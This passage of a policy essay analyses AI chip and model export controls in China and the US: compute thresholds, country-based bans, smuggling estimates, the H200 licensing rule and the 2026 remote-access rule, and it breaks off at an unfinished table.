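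The exemptions matter as much as the limits. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the proposals cover deploying restricted models abroad but exclude access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a hosted model. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote a ministry spokesperson as saying that the boundary depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

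| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or hosted software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Installed on the developer's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installed locally abroad in other cases | Needs a licence |
| Newly released as open source | Automatic licence |
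| Already public | Outside the controls |

A company needs a licence to install its restricted model on a foreign hospital's servers, but it can publish the same model worldwide with little more than a filing. This makes little sense as protection against misuse. It fits better with a wish to keep control of valuable technology without losing the foreign users and influence that open models have brought Chinese developers. The spokesperson said the aims included supporting open source as well as keeping AI safe and controllable.

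The API exemption is easier to defend on safety grounds, since the provider keeps control of the model. But someone who wants only the model's answers, not its weights, can still get them. The US rule of November 2026 is based on the opposite concern, that using chips remotely can do as much harm as possessing them.

Only part of the announcement took effect at once. The catalogue changes were a draft, open for comment until 15 November, although the headline of Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, makes them sound final. On 16 October, a duty to register before exporting any of the listed technologies began, and it covers exports already under way. It applies to sales and licences of the technology, and also when a foreign party becomes the owner or controller of the technology's Chinese owner. It lasts until the revised catalogue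 comes into force. Although capability triggers the rule, exporters must also declare the recipient, the destination and the intended use.

### The case for measuring the item

Any two engineers will calculate the same TPP for an H20. To check whether a threshold applies, an exporter needs only the chip's data sheet, and a model developer needs only its own training records. Neither has to investigate who owns the customer, and BIS does not have to gather evidence against anyone. Ordering through a front company does not help a buyer avoid the threshold, because the chip's TPP stays the same.

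A pure threshold also treats all users alike. The Chinese ministry stressed that its draft is not directed at any country, region or entity, and the text of the model limits supports this. This neutrality helps a government that wants other countries to adopt similar rules, since few will copy a list of another country's enemies. Firms can also still trade freely in anything below the threshold, such as the slower chip in the earlier calculation.

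Compute limits also spare small developers. If an H100 runs at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations a second, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or some $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Universities and most start-ups will not spend anywhere near that much. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute on these grounds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but they do not think it should decide by itself which safeguards a model needs.

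### Why the lines move

Between 2010 and 2024, the compute used for the largest training runs grew roughly four- to fivefold a year, according to the research group Epoch AI. At 4.5 times a year, compute grows tenfold in about 18 months. By June 2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above the EU's 10^25 threshold, which only a handful had exceeded when negotiators settled on it in 2023.

Developers learn over time to get the same capability from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about 27 months. A fixed compute threshold therefore catches more and more models that are no longer exceptional, and it begins to miss new models as capable as those it was written for. Raising the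 threshold corrects the first problem but makes the second worse.

Lawmakers know that their thresholds will become outdated. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold, and California's technology department must recommend updates every year from 2027. The Chinese ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from its catalogue promptly, 华尔街见闻 reports, but its record suggests that it revises the catalogue more slowly than the field advances. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, an English translation, combines a full text from December 2023 with changes from July 2025. Over those 19 months, the compute used in the largest training runs would have grown about elevenfold at Epoch's growth rate.

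The deeper objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger. Evo 2, a 2025 model of DNA from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion units of genetic sequence, which comes to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is far below every limit discussed so far, yet its developers excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data because they worried about misuse. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for biological models because they may be dangerous at lower compute. Developers can also make models more capable without a large new training run, by training a small model on a large one's answers or letting a finished model work longer on each problem.

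Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for rules to rely on it this heavily. If governments use compute limits anyway, she wants them to adjust the limits as the field changes, which is roughly what China's top-ten test does. Her argument is partly compatible with Heim and Koessler's. False alarms are tolerable when a compute threshold only triggers further testing, but the threshold still misses any dangerous model that falls below it. Compute is an even weaker basis for refusing exports, because the restriction then applies without anyone first examining the individual model.

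### Intrusion software

Attackers and defenders often need the same abilities, and a threshold restricts both. Governments faced this problem with software long before large language models. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items to control. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spying tools to repressive governments, its members added controls related to "intrusion software".

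The definition of intrusion software covered software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections, if it also extracted or changed data or altered a program's normal path so that it would run instructions from outside. The members tried to be careful, controlling only the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself.

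But security researchers also break into systems as part of their work. To show a manufacturer that a flaw is real, they often write a program that exploits it, and explaining how that program works can amount to sharing technology for developing intrusion software. When BIS proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of export licences. Later that year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a Tokyo hacking contest, where researchers win prizes for finding flaws, because moving their discoveries across borders was legally complicated. As a result, flaws that researchers would have reported to manufacturers could remain unfixed for longer.

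BIS did not adopt its proposal, and the United States went back to the other members. In December 2017 the members narrowed the wording and exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", along with software for updates that a system's owner has authorised. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, with a licence exception for legitimate cybersecurity work. The exception is unavailable for many government users in countries of concern and for exporters who know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a system without its owner's permission.

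The fix therefore reintroduced purpose, users and destinations, which a technical definition was supposed to make unnecessary. A more precise description of the software would not have helped much, because a defender's test program and an attacker's weapon can be identical.

China's draft faces the same difficulty. It would prohibit the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict the export of technology for finding vulnerabilities with AI. Treating vulnerability discovery more leniently is sensible, since defenders have to find flaws before they can repair them. Even so, a Chinese security company would have to wait for a licence to transfer this technology to a foreign bank, while criminals who already have similar tools would not have to wait.

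### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball, a policy analyst, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would apply rules to the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, whichever models those companies make. The rules would cover a company based on a measure of its overall activity, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

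Supporters of regulating companies rather than models argue that many of the risks don't come from a single model. A company may use a powerful system internally for months before releasing it, fail to protect its research from spies, or combine several models that each fall below the threshold. A regulator who examines the company's security and management can address all of these risks, without needing a new definition each time training methods change. Financial regulators already supervise banks as institutions as well as the products they sell. A spending threshold for companies also exempts small firms more reliably than a compute threshold does, because compute gets cheaper every year.

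SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. The law covers any company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. If the company and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the company is a "large frontier developer" and has more obligations.

The obvious gap is a capable developer with a small budget. On the same assumptions as before, the final training run for the example model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 6.3 million chip-hours, or $12.5 million. Salaries, experiments and failed runs can cost many times that, but a company could still build such a model on far less than $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works best if the most dangerous abilities appear first at the richest companies, which has mostly been true so far. It works less well for a developer that reproduces those abilities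 two years later at a fraction of the price.

Supervising developers would not replace export controls. Supervision can make a harmful release less likely and a model's weights harder to steal. But once the weights have left the company, a regulator who can only inspect the developer has no control over the person running them.

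## Country-based bans

A regulator can forbid domestic companies to supply a laboratory in a rival country, even though it cannot supervise the laboratory itself. To comply with a country-based ban, an exporter has to know which country a transaction belongs to. This can be hard to determine for AI, because the chips, the person using them and the company paying for them may all be in different countries.

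### Four meanings of jurisdiction

Suppose a company with a parent in Shenzhen rents 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor. Its Canadian engineer runs the training jobs from London. A rule based on jurisdiction could assign this arrangement to China, Malaysia, Canada or the United Kingdom.

| What the rule looks at | Country | Do US chip rules restrict it? |
|---|---|---|
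| Where the chips are | Malaysia | Only since November 2026 |
| Where the user sits | United Kingdom | No |
| Where the ultimate parent is based | China | Yes |
| The user's nationality | Canada | No |

The headquarters test in the third row dates from October 2023, when BIS extended its chip controls to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. At first it covered only purchases, so a company could generally rent chips that it was not allowed to own. Since November 2026 the test has also covered large rentals. The limit of 12 million units of total processing performance equals about 760 H100s, so the company in the example is well over it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims in the November rule about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable".

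US chip rules pay little attention to where the user sits, but AI companies often do when they block their models in certain regions.

Each criterion can be evaded differently. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Malaysia was looking into a Wall Street Journal story about Chinese engineers who had flown in with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia servers in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. No chip entered China, and the users were in Malaysia while they worked. According to Tom's Hardware, the engineers' company had earlier signed its rental agreement through a subsidiary in Singapore, and the data centre then asked the company to register in Malaysia to avoid scrutiny. A headquarters test would have caught both arrangements if someone had traced the subsidiary to its Chinese parent.

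### Deemed exports

Nationality matters mainly when people share know-how. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If a chip designer in Texas lets a Chinese colleague study controlled design files, the EAR treats this as an export to China by their employer, even if the files never leave the building. A similar rule covers releases abroad to people from third countries.

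BIS does not count US permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum as foreign persons. It classifies foreign persons by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in China and later became Canadian counts as Canadian. The State Department's rules on weapons technology consider every citizenship a person has ever held, so the same engineer would still count as Chinese under them. The Canadian in London would not normally receive any controlled technology by running jobs on a rented chip, since she doesn't learn how to make the chip that way.

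In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued the first broad controls on AI chips but exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirement for advanced chips and their technology. The rule also let foreign staff keep using technology for less advanced chips if they already had lawful access to it. American chip companies employ many Chinese engineers, so a strict nationality rule would have disrupted the industry the controls were meant to protect. The government used nationality much more broadly in June 2026, when its order against two Anthropic models covered all foreign persons.

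### From military buyers to all of China

Before October 2022, the United States tried to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military while allowing sales to Chinese businesses. A rule introduced that month required a licence to send chips above a certain performance level to anyone in China, and officials would deny applications by default.

The official reason was military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian research and industry available to its armed forces. In the rule, BIS wrote that the Chinese government spends heavily to remove barriers between the civilian and military sectors. BIS also listed the uses of advanced computing that worried it, including nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and mass surveillance.

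BIS addressed unknown end use most explicitly in the part of the rule on Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips. Earlier controls on such help generally applied only if the person knew of a forbidden use or user. BIS wrote that military-civil fusion "makes it more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses", which weakened those controls. It therefore required a licence even when the American could not determine the precise end use. BIS wrote this about chipmaking, but the restriction on AI chips follows the same logic.

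CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* makes the strongest case for this change. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Shell companies kept buying the banned chips, and the university built new supercomputers with them. The article argues that if any civilian buyer can pass chips to the military, preventing military use requires ending all chip sales to China. That would block sales of high-end AI chips even to an American company's data centre there.

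A second article by Gregory Allen, CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, adds evidence that the Chinese military wanted these chips. It describes a Georgetown University review of 21,088 Chinese military procurement contracts from April to November 2020. Every AI chip purchase in those contracts specified American products.

The Intel case is good evidence that chips will still reach the military if export rules block only a list of military buyers, but it is weaker evidence of how many civilian buyers pass chips on. The procurement contracts show what the army ordered, and a few resellers could have filled those orders while thousands of other Chinese companies kept their chips. Military-civil fusion is also a policy that Beijing is trying to carry out, not proof that every company takes part. If very few companies resell, the earlier arithmetic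 supports a country-based ban only where the resold chips could do very serious harm.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Stopping sales to China made it more attractive to route chips through other countries and to rent them there. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers.

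| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom | Few limits for companies based there |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | A cap for each country, with more for approved companies |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and Macau | Presumption of denial |

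The basic cap for a second-tier country was 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could double it by signing a security agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count towards the cap. Large American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad, but each had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the first tier and could place no more than 7% in any one second-tier country.

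These percentages limited how much computing power could build up outside the United States and its closest allies, regardless of whether a particular customer was dangerous. Such limits make sense if the main fear is that a country will host very large AI models beyond American control, but they are less suited to stopping smuggling, because a second-tier country with excellent customs officers started with the same cap as one with none.

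The rule also depended on where a company had its headquarters. A Polish company that wanted to build a data centre in Germany could not use the exception for first-tier countries, because Poland was in the second tier. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier, and the European Commission objected to this split in its single market. Nvidia called the rule misguided, and Microsoft warned that customers in the second tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. Both companies stood to lose sales, but the warning was plausible, since a country that expects to reach its cap has a reason to look for another supplier early.

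The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply. Industry and US partners were protesting against the rule at the time, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS said it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still mattered because some repeated older BIS guidance.

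BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, noting that it had "never been enforced". There is therefore no evidence on whether the tiers would have worked. However, BIS kept its claim to control advanced chips made anywhere in the world with US technology. The rule that rescinded the tiers also created new licence requirements for five countries, all formerly in the second tier.

### How many chips reached China anyway

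Researchers infer the total number of smuggled chips from the cases that come to light, because nobody counts smuggled chips at the border. They usually convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. A newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives an early estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled in 2024. The median was 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate covers two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company in a third country, order chips in large volumes and send some of them on. The researchers gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies,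 a range of plausible values, then ran the model many times with values drawn from those ranges.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) later estimated the total through 2025 in two ways. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The second estimates the Chinese black market separately, by multiplying the number of sellers by the volume each one handles, which gives a median of 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

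| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Much of this uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling investigators have found. If 150,000 of the H100-equivalents in the known cases reached China, and investigators had found 80% of all smuggling, the true total would be about 190,000. At 25%, Epoch AI's median assumption, it would be 600,000, and at 10% it would be 1.5 million. Epoch AI bases its assumption partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is about as easy to detect.

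Two alleged schemes, one involving Super Micro servers and the other Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases, or nearly 90%. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. In the Super Micro case, the indictment explicitly traces $510 million worth of servers to China, out of $2.5 billion in sales to the suspected front company.

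The three estimates support each other less than their overlapping ranges suggest. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes its 2024 figure from CNAS and uses a similar simulation for 2025, and Epoch AI uses CNAS's assumptions about sellers. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Super Micro case broke. The evidence is enough to show that smuggling was large, probably at least in the hundreds of thousands of chips, but not whether more or fewer chips got past the ban from one year to the next.

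### Transit and rented computing

Trade records offer a partial check on these models. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS (2026) puts their value at about $13.4 million, a tiny part of what the models imply. But it counted only shipments whose documents named the chips, and smugglers have labeled chips as tea or toys.

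Customs totals point to a much larger flow through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Exporters declaring a false destination could explain the $3.2 billion gap, but so could legitimate differences in recording. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record their expected destination. A server built in Malaysia and sold to China through Singapore could therefore appear in China's total but not in Malaysia's.

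Renting computing power abroad may matter more than smuggling chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total. They rent about 1 million of these abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, which is more than they get from any other source. The rental figure is the least certain part of the total, ranging from 600,000 to 1.8 million, because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. If it is roughly right, the largest gap in the ban was legal until BIS began to close it in November 2026.

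### Chinese substitutes

Chinese companies can also replace American chips with domestic ones. ChinaTalk estimates that domestic makers have supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents, roughly twice its estimate for smuggled chips. Huawei made about 700,000 of them. The domestic estimate is based on advertised peak speeds, and Chinese chips may do worse in practice because their software is less mature. Of the 22 notable models that CNAS counted as developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

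Critics of the ban argued from the beginning that it would help Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2022. Chinese designers needed customers to compete but could not win them without better chips, and the ban solved this problem by removing Nvidia. CSIS accepted this reasoning but replied that the United States had also restricted chip-design software, factory equipment and the components of that equipment, so Chinese designers would have plenty of customers but no advanced factory to make their chips.

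So far the reply has held up fairly well. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. However, the result depends on other governments. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together account for nearly 90% of global sales of chipmaking equipment, and Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls only in March 2023. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) identifies gaps between the United States' legal powers to impose such controls and those of allied governments.

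Defenders also say that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. Beijing announced more than $100 billion in semiconductor subsidies in 2014 and set a goal of replacing imported chips in 2015, long before the ban. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that even a pause in the controls would not end the subsidies, because China knows that the United States could cut off its supply again. China's behaviour supports this, since Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington allowed sales of the chip again in July 2025. But subsidies can only build factories, and Chinese cloud companies had kept choosing Nvidia when they could. The ban gave them a commercial reason to accept worse Chinese chips, and their orders now pay for the next generation.

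### Harmless users and the charge of discrimination

A Chinese cancer hospital that can't buy the best chips under the ban can still buy slower ones or use a hosted model.

Universities are a harder case. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Ties to the government do little to distinguish one buyer from another, because the state runs almost all universities in China. Ties to the defence industry are more worrying, but they do not show what these chips were for.

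China calls the controls discriminatory, and in December 2022 it opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization, whose members generally promise not to treat one member's trade worse than another's. The United States answered that the organisation should not review national security decisions. The controls do discriminate, since their purpose is to treat countries differently. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the United States has a narrower way to reduce the danger, and the Intel case suggests that a list of military buyers was not enough.

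The charge is stronger when a rule applies to people. A company's headquarters may indicate which government can give it orders, but a software engineer's passport is much weaker evidence of what she will do with a design file, and it doesn't show whether she has relatives whom a foreign government could threaten. Employers also go further than the rule requires. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the US Justice Department found that it had demanded foreign passports from permanent residents as part of its export checks. The export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, so they gave the company no reason to single these employees out.

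Defenders of deemed-export rules can reply that customs officers cannot stop know-how that people carry in their heads. That is a good argument for checking who has access to the most sensitive designs, but it does not justify basing access on citizenship when an employer can look at a person's work history and outside commitments.

### What a leaky ban can still do

The main argument for keeping a ban despite evidence of smuggling is that smuggled chips cost more and are harder to use in large numbers.

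The evidence on cost is mixed. Epoch AI puts black-market chip prices at up to twice the manufacturer's price. One order worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million, while another worth $180 million sold for $230 million. But the Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Weak demand or subsidies could explain the lower rental prices, which are hard to reconcile with a severe shortage at the time.

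The argument about scale is better. A vendor quoted in the press said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s, so it would take 26 years on 300 of them and a little over three months on 30,000 in one place. The Super Micro allegations suggest that a smuggler can supply 30,000, but doing so requires a front company large enough to attract attention. Nvidia also will not service a cluster of smuggled chips, but other engineers may be able to repair them, so it is unclear how much this matters.

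By a rough calculation, the ban kept out nearly three quarters of the computing power China would otherwise have bought. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and other newly restricted destinations had brought in 20% to 25% of its recent data-centre revenue. Leading chip designers have since supplied about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. If Chinese buyers had taken a fifth, they would have received 4 million. They actually got about 1.1 million from foreign suppliers, counting 460,000 bought legally (ChinaTalk's figure) and 660,000 smuggled (Epoch AI's). If the million rented abroad also counts as a leak, the share kept out drops below half. The assumption that China would have bought a fifth could easily be wrong, since American demand grew enormously after 2022 and China's share might have shrunk without any ban.

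A large reduction in the national total matters most if the danger comes from very large AI systems. It matters less for many of the military uses that BIS listed in 2022. A laboratory that simulates missile flight or trains a small model to recognise ships may need only a few hundred chips, and the black market can supply those. The ban is therefore easier to defend as a limit on China's overall AI capacity than as a way to keep American chips out of Chinese weapons research.

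The United States has since loosened the limit on capacity. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (IFP, 2026) estimates that the January 2026 change to case-by-case review could permit exports of up to one million chips as powerful as the H200. That would be about a million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled through 2025.

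## Rules that combine the three designs

The January 2026 policy on H200-class chips uses all three categories. It covers chips below a certain speed sold to buyers in China or Macau, and it excludes military users. Most working export rules combine conditions like this. They can allow sales to many harmless buyers whom a plain ban would refuse, but someone has to establish whether each added condition is met. The United States had such a rule for computers in the 1990s, and it lasted long enough to reveal its weaknesses.

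### Computer exports in the 1990s

American officials worried that fast computers would help other countries design nuclear weapons and missiles. In January 1996 the Clinton administration introduced controls with limits that depended on the country. The limits were set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of today's TPP.

| Tier | Examples | Fastest computer sold without an individual licence |
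|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No limit |
| 2 | Latin America, South Korea, Poland | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Almost nothing |

An exporter could therefore sell a 5,000-MTOPS machine to a civilian company in Moscow without a licence, but needed a licence to sell a military institute there anything above 2,000 MTOPS. For machines between those two figures, the exporter had to find out whether the customer was civilian or military. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, noted in 1998 that the new system had shifted this judgement from the government to exporters.

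The companies got it wrong almost at once. In 1996 Silicon Graphics sold four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two nuclear weapons design laboratories, and IBM machines went to the other, Arzamas-16. Neither company had a licence. The buyers made little effort to hide the purchases, which Russia's atomic energy minister announced himself in January 1997. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine, and Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003. Around the same time as the Russian sales, a Sun Microsystems computer sold through a Hong Kong reseller turned up at a military research institute in Changsha, China.

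In the Russian cases, the sellers knew how fast the machines were and which country they were going to, but the condition about the buyer failed. The Commerce Department responded in June 1997 by putting both laboratories on the Entity List, so exporters no longer had to work out what kind of buyers the laboratories were.

Congress added more conditions in November 1997. Exporters had to notify Commerce before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and the sale needed a licence if any one of several agencies objected within ten days. Commerce also had to check every such computer after delivery. GAO warned that a visit could confirm where a computer was but could hardly establish how its owner used it. The House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China allowed no visits until June 1998, and it considered the terms China then accepted inadequate.

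Meanwhile, ordinary computers kept getting faster. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as powerful enough to fall under the export restrictions. Between July 1999 and January 2002, two administrations announced five increases in the third-tier limit for civilian buyers, from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The third, in August 2000, set a single limit of 28,000 for civilian and military buyers, ending the distinction that had made the rule precise. That December GAO called the system ineffective, partly because a buyer could link many cheap computers into a cluster that exceeded the limit.

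### H200 licences for China

The January 2026 rule also allows sales to civilian but not military buyers in the same country, and it requires much more paperwork. The Federal Register (2026) lists nine certifications that an exporter must supply to get case-by-case review. Without them, officials refuse the licence by default.

AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so the limit of 21,000 seems to have been set to fit products already on sale. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above it.

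A volume cap limits how much computing power China can get this way. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount American customers have received. If American customers have received 1.5 million H200s, for example, at most 750,000 may go to China and Macau. The exporter must also show that these sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. Both requirements apply regardless of how dangerous a particular buyer is.

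The certifications about users are the most ambitious part. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no listed or military party will get remote access to them. It must obtain a description of the buyer's customer screening and submit it to BIS with a list of intended remote users with ties to China, Russia or six other countries. The terms also cover what is trained on the chips. A buyer that rents out the chips may not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees, and may not give a forbidden user remote access to an algorithm trained on them.

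The end-use conditions are also very hard to enforce. An independent American laboratory tests the speed and memory of a sample from every shipment, but no comparable third party checks what the buyer does with the chips in China. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) describe verifying end use there as structurally very difficult, since buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. They add that sending the chips through an American laboratory also lets the United States collect a 25% tariff. The rule's best evidence therefore concerns the chips' performance, which was never much in doubt, and it relies on statements for evidence of their use.

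BIS expected about 100 additional licence applications a year. US law keeps individual licensing decisions confidential, so outsiders learn about approvals and refusals mainly from the companies involved. In late February 2026, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers. Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let them in.

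Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing also set conditions, approving imports selectively and sometimes requiring the buyer to take a minimum amount of Chinese chips. They write that the policy could allow about a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories are expected to produce in 2026. Given the early approvals, the million figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

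### Section 744.24 taken apart

The H200 rule limits remote access only for chips sold under its licences. Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries, and BIS had long accepted this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the position to a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed it in 2014. The rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that position by adding section 744.24 to the regulations. A supplier needs a licence when all of the following conditions are met.

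| Condition | Content | Who can best establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology | The supplier |
| Place | A data centre in any country | The supplier |
| Quantity | More than 12 million TPP of computing power provided to the customers described below | The data-centre operator |
| Customers | Headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China | The operator, with help from company registers |
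| Knowledge | The supplier knows the above, or is aware of a high probability of it | Investigators, often years later |

The limit equals about 760 H100s or H200s, 2,400 of the older A100s or 300 of the newer B200s.

This is a lot of computing power for most purposes but a modest amount for training a large model. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s perform about 10^25 operations in a year, so they would need more than ten years to reach the Californian and Chinese threshold of 10^26. But they could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in roughly four months. The limit therefore hinders the training of the very largest models but still allows the training of some that were near the frontier two years ago.

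The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at each of two sites. If the sites are linked, the total is 1,000 and the supplier needs a licence; otherwise, each site is below the limit. Counting only linked sites together makes some sense, because training one large model across unconnected sites is difficult. But running a finished model for many users, or training many small ones, is much easier to divide.

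Tang and Tran had described this weakness in February, when such thresholds were still proposals. If a customer can split a job across about ten clusters, the threshold may have to be about ten times lower to catch it. For section 744.24, that would mean about 76 H100s, a number that a university or a start-up might rent. To recognise that ten small customers were one, cloud providers would also have to compare payment details and usage patterns across accounts, most of which would belong to lawful users.

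The control also applies to the hardware after the sale, even if its operator had no part in the original export. Normally, a foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled American content can fall outside the EAR. Morrison Foerster notes that reexporters cannot rely on that exemption here, so putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not free them from the control.

Operators that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests BIS is relying on its control over chip exports. It has doubtful authority over rentals that its own opinions used to permit, but it can certainly refuse an operator's next shipment of chips.

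BIS calls section 744.24 an end-use control, but as the Osaka example showed, it depends mainly on the number of chips and where the customer is headquartered. It covers a Chinese hospital group that rents 800 H100s to read medical scans, but not a Chinese company that uses 700 to design missile parts, because 700 is below the limit. Only the older catch-all controls could restrict the missile work, and they apply only if the supplier knows or should have known about it.

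### One customer under several rules

The January and November rules can treat the same Chinese company very differently. Suppose it wants H200s and is not on any list.

| What the company wants to do | Licence needed? | How officials review the application |
|---|---|---|
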